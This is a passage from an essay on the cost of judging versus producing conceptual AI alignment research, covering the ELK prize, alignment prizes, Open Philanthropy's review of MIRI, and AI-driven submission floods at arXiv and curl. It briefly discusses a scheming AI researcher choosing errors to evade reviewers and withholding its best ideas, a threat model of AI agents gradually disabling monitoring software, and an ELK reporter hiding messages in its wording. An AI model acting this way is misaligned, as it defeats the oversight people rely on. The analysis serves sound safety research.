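Reviewers also use what they know about the author. They usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to do honest research, and Carlsmith notes that this kind of evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. A volunteer whom nobody on the project has met falls between the colleague and the AI system. The organisers know roughly how people reason and why they might exaggerate, but they have never seen this person work. They could learn more by talking through an argument with the volunteer, but that takes time and gives up some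 of the advantage of accepting work from strangers.

All of the problems in the table can occur without sabotage. Carlsmith says reviewers need a higher standard if an AI researcher might be scheming, because the system could choose errors to get past them. It could also withhold its best ideas, which checking the submitted work would not reveal. A human volunteer could do both too, but one volunteer can't produce thousands of papers.

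### What a reviewer of a new threat model has to do

Suppose a stranger submits this threat model. A company uses AI agents to maintain the software that monitors its other AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and it rewards the agents for reducing false alarms. Over several months, the agents make hundreds of small changes, each of which looks reasonable to the person who approves it. Together, the changes leave the software unable to detect a serious attack. No agent planned this, and nobody noticed because the company reviewed the changes one at a time.

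The argument is hard to judge partly because it sounds plausible. A reviewer would have to work through most of the steps below before accepting it as a reason to redirect other people's work. The hours listed are invented.

| Step | Author's hours | Reviewer's hours | Does the reviewer repeat the author's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the idea, including time spent on ideas that failed | 40 | 0 | No |
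| State exactly what happens and under what conditions | 6 | 1 | No, reading is enough |
| Find out whether somebody has already described it | 6 | 3 | Partly |
| Check facts, such as how companies review changes | 6 | 2 | Partly, if the author gives sources |
| Check that each step leads to the next | 4 | 2 | Partly |
| Look for objections and missing possibilities | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| Estimate how likely and how harmful it is | 6 | 6 | Yes |
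| Total | 80 | 26 | |

The reviewer doesn't have to search for the idea, which is half of the author's work. Reading a clear description and checking its sources is also faster than producing them. But the reviewer can't rely on the author's list of objections, because the author may have missed the most important one. For example, the company might notice that alarms had become suspiciously rare, or it might already test the software every week with simulated attacks. To find such objections, the reviewer has to imagine how the scenario could fail, as the author should have done.

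The reviewer also has to make a fresh judgement of how likely the danger is. If the author arrived at a figure of, say, 5% mostly by intuition, the reviewer can't check it by repeating a calculation. Two reviewers could accept every step of the argument and still disagree about whether the danger deserves one researcher or fifty.

By these figures, judging takes about a third as long as producing. The weak claim is therefore true, but in the simple form of the test the organisers save time only if more than about 33% of submissions are good. A reviewer who skips the last two steps needs only 8 hours, which lowers that threshold to 10%. But if those steps catch persuasive mistakes, skipping them would lose more than it saves, because f would rise.

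Reviewers can save time by doing the quick steps first and stopping when a submission fails. If 60% of submissions fail within the first 8 hours, the average review takes 8 + 0.4 × 18, or 15.2 hours, and an open call saves time if more than 19% of submissions are good. But if three organisers must each be convinced before the project changes direction, and each works through every step alone, reviewing a single accepted threat model takes 78 hours, almost as long as producing it.

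The result depends heavily on the 40 hours in the first row. Even a slow review could be worthwhile if the organisers would have needed 400 hours to think of the idea, or would never have thought of it. But if any of them would have had the idea after an afternoon's discussion, reviewing it would take them longer than doing the work themselves.

Contributors can reduce the work of judging by finding parts of the argument that an experiment can test. Somebody could give AI agents a small monitoring system, reward them for reducing false alarms, and measure whether the system still catches simulated attacks after 200 changes. If it does, the threat model becomes much less convincing, at least for those agents. If it doesn't, reviewers have evidence that the effect can happen, but they still have to judge whether a real company would overlook it and how far the result applies to more capable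 agents. Other volunteers could look for objections, so that the organisers need only check the ones they receive. How much that helps depends on whether volunteers find the objections that matter. Contests and expert reviews provide some evidence of how well people judge such work in practice.

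## What happened when conceptual work was collected and judged

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center, then a group of about two researchers led by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ideas on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Anyone could enter, and the centre received 197 proposals.

In the problem, an AI system protects a diamond in an imaginary vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow, who can see the diamond only through a camera. If a thief or the AI system tampers with the camera, the picture may show a diamond that is no longer there. But the AI system can predict what the camera will show, so it presumably has some internal record of what happened. The centre wanted a way to train a "reporter", a program that reads this record and answers questions about it truthfully.

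People can reward the reporter only for answers they believe are right. As long as they understand what is going on, a reporter that gives true answers therefore gets the same score as one that gives whatever answers a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when somebody has fooled the camera, which is when the truth matters. A good proposal has to make training favour the truthful reporter.

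### Proposals and counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center treats this research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who tries to describe a possible situation in which the method would produce the wrong reporter. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples the centre already had and offered at least $5,000 for any proposal that the breaker could defeat only with a new one.

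This made rejection much quicker than acceptance. To reject a proposal, the judges needed one situation, however unlikely, in which it failed, and they often had one on the list. To accept a proposal as a solution, they would have had to convince themselves that no such situation existed, and there is no natural point at which to stop looking for one. The contest avoided that problem by giving prizes to proposals that didn't fail in any of the listed situations, so a prize did not mean that the judges thought a method would work.

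One popular proposal rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task, on the theory that true answers are more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. The judges' first counterexample was a reporter that hides messages to the second system in its choice of words. They thought this was nearly always possible, so proposals that failed here received only an honourable mention. Other entrants anticipated this problem and restricted the reporter to short, mutually consistent answers. The judges' counterexample to those proposals was a reporter that hides its messages in claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. This counterexample required an extra assumption about the world, so the proposals won prizes.

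A counterexample can also defeat many proposals at once. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the submissions into roughly sixteen families, averaging about eleven proposals each, and explains what is wrong with each family. During the contest, the centre could post a new counterexample that later entries had to address. This saved judging time, but the same proposal could win $5,000 in January and nothing in February. Entrants could email a rough outline first and, if the centre had time, hear whether it was likely to qualify.

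The judges still had to decide what counted as a new counterexample. Some proposals let the reporter choose which parts of the AI system's internal record to read. The centre could defeat these with an argument that was technically new but had the same structure as one on its list, and it was unsure whether such proposals deserved prizes. It acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It expected that it had made plenty of mistakes but did not have time to correct them.

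The format can also reject useful work. The centre wanted a method that would succeed even in the worst case, and it did not know whether its counterexamples would come up in practice. A method that worked on every AI system people build could still be rejected for failing on a hypothetical one. As with the rule against programs that contain loops, organisers accept a low s (the chance that good work gets through) to keep f (the chance that bad work gets through) low.

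### What the centre got for its time

The centre awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. About 16% of the proposals won a prize and another 12% received an honourable mention. This was a good result by the standard set in the rules, and the number and quality of the entries surprised the centre.

The centre learned less from the entries than those figures suggest. Several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The list of winners credits sixteen people or teams with versions of the idea about helping a second AI system. The rules also offered $50,000 for a proposal that was new to the centre and either seemed promising enough or could be defeated only with a new idea. The centre's largest prize was $20,000, so apparently no entry met that standard. If none of the 197 did, the underlying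 rate of such entries is probably below about 1.5%.

The centre published no judging times, but two people working full time for eight weeks have 640 hours, which gives a rough upper limit of about 3.2 hours per proposal. The production figure comes from one entrant, Holden Karnofsky, who estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours in total, including the time he took to understand the problem. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that his proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on the centre's board. If his time was typical and the two researchers had little help, judging would have taken at most about 13% as long as producing.

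By the simple form of the test, a ratio of 13% is just low enough if every prize-winning proposal counts as good (16%), and far too high if only new and promising ones do (under 1.5%). But the test compares judging time with the time the organisers would have needed to produce a good proposal themselves, and Karnofsky's 25 hours or so are a poor substitute for that. The centre had spent about nine months on ELK without solving it. If its researchers would have needed 500 hours to find a promising new approach, even a rate of 1% could have made the contest worthwhile, because at 3.2 hours per proposal they would have spent 320 hours on judging for each one they found.

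A year later, a moderator of the forum where the alignment community discussed the contest knew of no entry that people had considered especially promising. But besides finding a solution, the centre wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and Karnofsky described the contest as mostly a way to find people to hire. An entry that fails as a proposal can still show how its author thinks. When used for hiring, the contest is closer to the careful selection in Ouchi's research laboratories than to a software project that accepts patches.

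### A prize that took too much of its organisers' time

An earlier competition, the AI Alignment Prize, had no list of counterexamples to speed up judging. It ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Share rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | 14% |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

*Announcement* reports that the two organisers of the last round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev, awarded $20,000 of Christiano's money. The two first prizes went to Alexander Turner, for a way to discourage AI systems from having side effects, and to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, for *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

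The organisers thought that the prize's lack of prestige and the amount of their time it took had limited participation and impact. They don't seem to have published how many hours they spent, or how much of that time went into reading entries rather than publicity and correspondence. Still, no round had more than 40 entries, and a software project with good tests could handle 40 patches with little effort.

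*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports that a later competition drew 118 submissions on two problems: AI systems learning the wrong goal from their training, and building systems that let people correct them.

### Twelve reviewers and five results

In 2016 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy tried a much more thorough way of judging conceptual work. It was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, and found MIRI's research unusually hard to evaluate. MIRI chose five recent results it considered noteworthy. The results were mathematical, but their value for safety depended on an argument that advanced AI systems would face similar problems, and nobody could test that argument.

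Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. One of its officers, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Then Dewey, two colleagues and the advisers met for a day.

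These figures allow a rough estimate of how long judging the work took compared with producing it. The eight-hour meeting of seven people took 56 person-hours, or 156 with Dewey's time. Open Philanthropy did not publish how long the reviews took, but at ten hours each, the 17 or so reviews would add 170 hours, for a total of 326. The advisers compared the five results with what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years, or roughly 2,000 to 6,000 hours. On these assumptions, judging took between 5% and 16% as long as producing.

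That supports Leike's weak claim that judging is easier than producing. But a verification cost means little without an error rate, and Open Philanthropy could not state one. Even after this work, it was not confident that it fully understood the research. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund, though it called the second conclusion especially tentative. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered.

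The estimate also leaves out MIRI's time. MIRI's senior staff spent so long answering questions that Open Philanthropy counted this as one of its reasons for making a grant. A project with hundreds of contributors couldn't talk at such length with all of them.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) makes it possible to compare reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts. One of the papers was about predicting the results of computations when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays. Two academics reviewed it:

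| Question | First academic | Second academic |
|---|---|---|
| How long would it take someone else to get similar results? | An expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof | A competent graduate student would need a day or two |
| Had others studied the problem? | Yes, and some earlier results already covered unlimited delays | Not with unlimited delays, as far as the reviewer knew |
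| Were the proofs correct? | There were specific errors in an important step, probably fixable | The arguments were too loose, with doubts about different passages |
| Did the results matter for the larger question? | They were only vaguely relevant | They added very little |

At NeurIPS, committees often disagreed about whether to accept a paper. Here the two academics gave similar, unfavourable verdicts, but they differed about the related work. One listed a substantial literature, parts of which the paper had missed or described wrongly, while the other knew of hardly any. Their estimates of the difficulty differed by a factor of about ten or more. A funder who saw only the verdicts would have overestimated how much the reviewers agreed.

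MIRI could resolve some of these objections. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares, the institute's director, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and pointed to a note in which one of the paper's authors filled in the disputed steps. The first academic had also asked why the paper did not use a simpler standard method. Soares replied that the paper included an example meant to show that this method fails. Anyone with the right training can check both replies. A proof in Lean would have settled the dispute about the steps without taking up the academic's time.

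Relevance was harder to settle. Another paper showed how a proof-checking system could reason about versions of itself. An outside reviewer was impressed, called the results an important milestone, and thought that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that real AI systems would have the problem it addressed. One expected such systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, not by proving theorems, and rated the paper less promising than usual. The other thought that systems reasoning with probabilities would probably not run into the problem, but still rated the paper about as promising as other safety research.

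Both advisers said that they were not well qualified to assess the technical side of that paper. An adviser on a third paper, asked how it might turn out to matter for safety, said one way was if the adviser had misunderstood it, which seemed "very possible".

### A prediction made before the reviews

Before sending out the papers, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict what the reviewers would say. Soares gave the paper on delayed answers an 8% chance of a "good" verdict from outside reviewers, a 57% chance of "meh" and a 35% chance of "bad". His prediction for the paper about self-reference was less accurate. He gave it a 10% chance of "good", but the outside reviewer liked it very much.

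MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much longer discussions. If that was right, an unfavourable review was weak evidence that the work was bad. Suppose a funder thinks some work has a 50% chance of being good, and reviewers are unimpressed by 60% of good work and 90% of bad work. One unfavourable review lowers the chance that the work is good only to 40%. If reviewers were equally likely to be unimpressed by good and bad work, the review wouldn't change that chance.

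Any research group has a motive to say this about its critics, but Yudkowsky gave a specific reason for it in an email that Soares later published. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, so that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think "Oh I could have thought of that." Open Philanthropy had asked its outside reviewers how hard it would be for somebody else to derive the results. That is a reasonable question about a proof, but people can easily underestimate how long it takes to find a simple idea once they have read it. Reviewers who made this mistake would set c_o, the organiser's own production time, too low in the inequality.

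Many ideas seem obvious because they are obvious. Soares hoped the institute's mathematical intuitions would be easier to judge once it had a longer record of solving problems or failing to solve them. This is a sensible way to judge a research group over ten years, but it doesn't help an organiser judge a stranger's first essay.

### One favourable review

The fifth result in the 2016 review was an early version of "logical induction", a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, and no outside academics did.

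After MIRI published the work, a respected machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety gave it a very positive review. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) lists this review as one of two main reasons for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, which raised annual funding to two and a half times the earlier amount. The other was that Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the field, so a large one would look less like a special endorsement. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

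Giving so much weight to one review may have been right. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with this combination of qualifications who was as enthusiastic, and a reader who understands both the mathematics and its purpose may notice what twelve others missed. But a funder that keeps looking for reviewers will eventually find an enthusiastic one. If each reviewer independently had a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about weak work, the chance that at least one of thirteen would be is about 75%.

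Nobody can calculate from this history how often the reviewers were wrong, because there is no correct answer to check either grant decision against. The larger grant, made about a year later, shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to act on a more favourable view of work it had already spent hundreds of hours trying to judge, but not that the first reviewers had misjudged MIRI.

### Lower scores for novel proposals

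Medical research offers a more controlled test of whether experts undervalue unfamiliar ideas. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real research grant competition at a university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise.

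Random assignment matters because experts normally review work in their own area, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects the proposal or the reviewer's match with it. But the researchers could not assign novelty at random. Very novel proposals may have been worse on average, and the study had no independent measure of which ones deserved funding. Medical evaluators also share more standards than people who argue about superhuman AI do.

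If the same tendency affects alignment research, an open call would be most likely to lose the contributions its organisers could not have produced. Adding reviewers wouldn't help if most of them shared the bias. The result about expertise also complicates the usual advice to find the closest expert, because that person may know a field's problems so well that every proposal in it looks weak.

### Whether anyone would write good reviews

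Alignment researchers publish much of their conceptual work on the Alignment Forum, a website without formal peer review. Its sister site, LessWrong, holds a yearly review in which users reassess older posts and vote on them. A person who helps run both sites proposed using this review to evaluate alignment posts from 2021, because many researchers had told him that the field needed more reviewing. Users had nominated 88 such posts.

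One experienced researcher doubted that the proposal would work, though it had named him as a supporter. He had often complained about confused posts that stated conclusions without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he didn't expect them to. He predicted that they would repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing and say little about the details.

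Another participant replied that reviewers don't have to be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. The researcher agreed that he had overstated the point, but still did not expect reviewers to catch the problems. Whether they would depends on how strongly their errors correlate with the authors', and those errors are unlikely to be independent in a small field where people read the same posts and learn from the same mentors.

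Somebody else suggested splitting each review into one part on whether the research was important and another on whether its details were right. Judging by the reviews of MIRI's papers, this would probably be useful, because the details are what authors and reviewers can settle. A reader who trusts the reviewer on the details can then judge the importance without repeating all the work.

The doubtful researcher already wrote reviews, mostly as private feedback to authors whose views he knew. He guessed that writing them for the public would take about ten times as much work, because he would have to address people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. If private feedback takes three hours, a public review would take about 30. That could still save time overall if fifty people would otherwise each spend an hour checking the same details, but the reviewer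 would have to give up nearly a working week for their benefit.

He also estimated that he had spent about six months in total debating the field's basic disagreements. Another participant thought that such debates had produced good work and changed many readers' minds, but not the debaters'. Someone proposed a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. Paying reviewers could get them to spend more time on each paper, but the doubtful researcher mainly worried that they would not notice what was wrong.

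## What changes when AI makes contributions cheap

Holden Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on the ELK contest in 2022, and few people would have put in that much time with nothing to say. The effort of writing kept out a lot of weak work without taking any of the organisers' time. AI can now write a proposal as long as his, in the right format and vocabulary, within minutes. A project that loses this filter can become harder to distribute, even if it receives more contributions.

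### How the share of good submissions falls

People decide whether to submit something by weighing the work against what they expect to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that authors would work up to 40 hours to be sure of having an essay accepted. An author with a 90% chance of acceptance would then work up to 36 hours, and one with a 5% chance up to 2 hours. If an essay takes 20 hours to write, only the first author will submit one. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, both will, and there may be far more authors like the second.

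Suppose also that the organisers' check passes 90% of good submissions and 5% of bad ones. The table shows what happens if submissions rise tenfold and none of the extra ones are good.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Good submissions | 200 | 200 |
| Good submissions accepted | 180 | 180 |
| Bad submissions accepted | 40 | 490 |
| Share of accepted work that is good | 82% | 27% |
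| Checking time per good submission accepted, at 6 hours each | 33 hours | 333 hours |

The organisers are as careful as before, but most of what they accept is now bad. To make 82% of accepted submissions good again, they would have to cut f, the chance of accepting a bad submission, from 5% to about 0.4%. They also need 60,000 hours to read everything. If they still have only 6,000 hours and pick 1,000 submissions at random, they will accept about 18 good ones instead of 180.

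This example is deliberately pessimistic because it leaves out the help AI gives good authors. If good submissions also rose tenfold, their share, p, would stay at 20%, and the organisers' only problem would be a shortage of time. AI could also raise p by improving the work of weak authors.

The organisers can use AI themselves, though, which weakens the case for asking strangers. If AI drafts essays at almost no cost and one draft in ten is good, an organiser who judges perfectly can get a good essay by reading ten drafts, which takes 60 hours. Strangers who use the same AI save the organiser time only if more than one in ten of their submissions is good, so they have to add something, such as a better idea or their own checking.

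### Achim's model of peer review

Making research easier to produce can do harm even when the number of researchers stays the same. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models peer review as a problem of hidden information, in which researchers know how good their work is but the editor doesn't. The editor sees only a submission's scope, roughly how ambitious and extensive it is, and uses this to decide how thoroughly reviewers should examine it. Researchers benefit when review establishes the value of their work, but producing that work takes effort. Reviewers volunteer their time and give more of it when they expect each hour to establish more knowledge.

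In this model, a paper's scope signals how strong the researcher is because greater scope takes more work. A weak researcher could imitate a strong one by producing a more ambitious-looking paper, but won't if the better review isn't worth the extra work. AI reduces that work, so imitation becomes more attractive.

The editor can respond by demanding even more scope, but reviewers then have more to check. Achim proves that keeping a fixed difference in reward between strong and weak submissions eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. The editor can also reduce the difference by giving strong work less scrutiny than it deserves and weak work more. Reviewers then spend more of their time on less valuable work, so each hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge.

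Reviewers respond by giving fewer hours, which makes the loss larger. Suppose the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the time spent, and 1% more reviewer time would establish 0.5% more knowledge. The cut in hours then turns a small loss of, say, 3% into one of 4%. Once contributions are easy enough to produce, making them even easier can't increase reviewer time or verified knowledge, and may reduce both. The decline can also level off if the editor stops trying to tell researchers apart.

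The result reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. Nobody then gains by imitating stronger work, and making contributions easier to produce leaves reviewer time and verified knowledge at least as high as before. A project that checks proofs in Lean is close to this case, at least for correctness, because making a weak proof look ambitious doesn't help it pass. A project that collects essays about future AI systems is much closer to the case where quality is hidden.

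Achim's results are theorems about a model, and they don't establish how easy production must become before the decline begins. Achim also assumes that AI doesn't change how much effort reviewing takes. Achim shows that better verification technology would raise both reviewer time and verified knowledge, so the outcome depends on whether production or verification improves faster. Even if less knowledge is verified, society might be better off overall, because research takes fewer resources to produce.

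Some of the evidence Achim cites fits the model. In one study, more sophisticated writing was associated with greater publication success for papers that people wrote unaided, but with less success for papers written with AI help. Good prose may now mislead editors who once used it as a rough sign of good research.

The evidence that reviewers are withdrawing is weaker. In a large submission system, the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled, so acceptances probably stayed about the same or rose slightly. The share had also been falling at some journals long before AI could write papers.

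### More papers and new limits

Submissions have grown. Achim reports that submissions to Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, rose about 20%, from 3.5 million articles in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. Springer Nature's grew by more than 30% to 3.1 million. At arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, they rose 14.3%, from 248,823 to 284,486. For comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

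Submissions to arXiv have since grown much faster. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then doubled again in two. In September 2026, staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. These figures don't measure the quality of the papers.

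arXiv first restricted the kinds of paper that AI makes easiest to write. Under a rule from October 2025, which *Attention Authors* (2025) announced, computer science surveys and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. In the explanation quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, arXiv said that AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research results.

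arXiv now relies on others to judge submissions, as Inspect Evals did when it preferred evaluations that others had published. Position papers are the computer science papers most like conceptual essays, because they argue for a view. But relying on outside judgment would work badly for conceptual alignment research, because many alignment essays appear on forums and never go to a journal.

The next restriction lets arXiv suspend authors for a year if a paper contains clear proof that they didn't check what an AI wrote, such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). A moderator can confirm a false reference quickly. But Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that experts doubt anyone can enforce this at scale. An author can also easily remove the obvious signs without checking the argument.

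Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited every submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that how much science people can post now depends on moderators' spare time, not on how much good science there is.

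### Real bugs that don't matter

The share of bad submissions can also fall again. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has many billions of installations, and its maintainers used to pay for reports of security flaws. They then received many invented reports produced with AI. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes one in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026): the supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the crash never happened. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

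In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. Ending the payments may have helped, since it removed a reason to send in guesses. AI models also improved over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

The maintainers' work still grew. In May, reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, at more than one a day, according to a post quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 describes about ten a day. Assessing a report takes hours or days, and better reports take longer, according to his slides. An invented crash is easy to dismiss once somebody finds that the function doesn't exist, but with a real fault, somebody has to work out whether it lets an attacker do harm.

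One batch of reports shows why. In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

p was 91% if a good report is one that identifies a real problem, but only 11% if it has to identify a real vulnerability. At four hours per report, near the low end of Stenberg's range, the maintainers would have spent 36 hours for each vulnerability they confirmed. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had run into them. The 11% figure is also low partly because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. AI had become good at finding faults that a test can reproduce, which is the part of the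 work that is easy to verify, but people still had to decide which faults mattered.

Contributions can also fail by repeating earlier ones. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist who has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years, explains in *Moratorium* (2026) that he won't look at any submitted after 25 November 2026 until he has published updated lists of known errors. A random sample had shown that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones. The lists should let readers check for repeats themselves. Stenberg also gets duplicate reports from people who run the same AI tools on the same code.

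curl has responded by sharing the work. Since 26 October, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), people must report low- and medium-severity problems in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, only to spread it among more people. The project also allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

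### Recording an argument as a graph

If people must judge more arguments, authors could make each one easier to judge. Ma blames prose for much of the work readers do to reconstruct an argument, because it puts claims, evidence and assumptions into a single sequence and omits some of the connections between them. In prose, an author can also admit a limitation in one paragraph and ignore it in another.

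Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a graph whose nodes are short claims, pieces of evidence, assumptions and definitions, and whose links show what supports or contradicts what. A reviewer who doubts a claim can attach an objection to it, and the author has to answer the objection or change the claim's status. A program flags structural faults, such as a claim marked as supported when nothing in the graph supports it.

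In the earlier threat model, where AI agents gradually weaken a company's monitoring software, one node would be the assumption that the company reviews changes one at a time. Another would be the claim that hundreds of harmless-looking changes can add up to a dangerous one. Somebody who knows how companies review software could examine the first node without reading the rest, and attach the objection that many companies also test the whole system every week.

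The idea comes from a tool for planning proofs in Lean, which helped many people, including non-experts, work on separate parts of a large proof. Lean can confirm that each part of a proof is finished, but nothing can do that for a claim about how companies behave. Ma has built a prototype and hypothesizes that it saves reviewers time, but has not measured this.

The possible saving also looks small for conceptual work. In the invented review of that threat model, understanding the argument and checking its facts and steps took 5 of the reviewer's 26 hours, so halving that time would save two and a half hours. The reviewer spent most of the time looking for missing objections and estimating the danger, and a graph of the author's reasoning doesn't show which objections are missing. The graph could still help several reviewers divide the search.

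Some arguments are also hard to divide. Ma's claim that science's filters have weakened depends on three premises together: producing papers used to take a lot of effort, it no longer does, and checking them hasn't become easier to the same degree. No premise is enough alone, so the prototype lets authors join them in a "synthesis" node that explains the combined inference in prose. Ma acknowledges that an author can hide the hardest step in such a node. AI can also produce a plausible graph as easily as a plausible essay, although a reviewer may find it easier to catch a false link than a vague paragraph.

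### AI critics and debate

AI criticism is meant to shorten the slowest part of the review, the 12 hours spent looking for objections. If an AI critic lists ten objections and the reviewer needs 15 minutes to assess each, that step takes two and a half hours. In a debate, a second AI system defends the essay, and the reviewer has to decide only the narrower points on which the two systems still disagree. Both methods are forms of scalable oversight.

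These methods rely on a flaw being quicker to confirm than to find, as it was in Leike's experiment with summaries. They don't help with an objection that no AI system raises. An objection is more likely to be missed if the same model wrote and criticised the essay, because it may overlook the same thing twice. Using several models helps less than one might hope, since Kohli found that nine models were worth only about two independent votes on a much simpler task.

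Ma is also pessimistic about AI reviewers, citing tests in which they missed too many serious errors in scientific papers to be useful as filters. Models improve quickly, so those results may already be out of date. But even if AI reviewers became much better, organisers of conceptual work couldn't easily tell how much better they were.

Carlsmith suggests using experiments to make progress on this. Automated researchers like those Chen and colleagues tested could run huge numbers of studies on oversight. For example, they could give people difficult questions with known answers, add an AI critic or a debate, and measure how often each method leads people to accept a wrong answer. A method that worked in many fields would deserve some trust in conceptual research too. Deciding whether success on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them would still require conceptual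 judgement.

### Screening in stages

Organisers can also screen submissions before full review. Suppose that in the tenfold case above, a six-minute screen passes 90% of good submissions and 20% of bad ones, and only those that pass get the six-hour check. The organisers then spend about 13,800 hours instead of 60,000. They accept 162 good submissions and 98 bad ones, so 62% of what they accept is good, compared with 27% without the screen.

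Each good submission still takes 85 hours of checking, compared with 33 before AI. The calculation also assumes that errors in the two checks are unrelated. If the bad essays that pass a quick look are the persuasive ones, more than 5% of them will probably also pass the full check.

An automatic first stage would save more time, but contributors can learn to pass it. If an author submits 20 versions of a bad essay, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing an AI screen, at least one will pass 64% of the time. Writing 20 versions used to take a lot of work, but with AI it takes very little. Limiting each author to two attempts keeps the chance below 10%, unless authors can run the screening model themselves and test versions before submitting.

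Achim's model supports the same warning. Better preliminary information helps the editor more as production gets easier, but Achim assumes a signal that authors can't manipulate. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, doubts that such a signal exists for scientific quality. She separates checks for basic integrity, such as whether the references are real, from checks that stand in for quality, such as whether a study was publicly planned in advance. If reviewers reward the second kind, authors will work on passing them and neglect things that no program rewards, such as better theory.

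For conceptual work, a sensible first stage might be a one-page summary of the main claim, the assumption most likely to be wrong and the best objection the author knows. ELK's organisers did something similar by letting entrants send a rough outline. A person can read a page in minutes, and an AI system can look for earlier versions of the idea. But a quick reader may reject an idea because it is unfamiliar, as the medical reviewers who gave novel proposals lower scores may have done.

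### Fees and quotas

A submission fee restores some of the deterrent that AI removed by making essays quicker to write. In the first example, the weak author now spends one hour on an essay and expects a gain worth two hours' income. If the fee were also worth two hours' income, that author would expect to lose by submitting, while the strong author would still expect a large gain. If the organisers refund the fee on acceptance, the strong author loses it only one time in ten.

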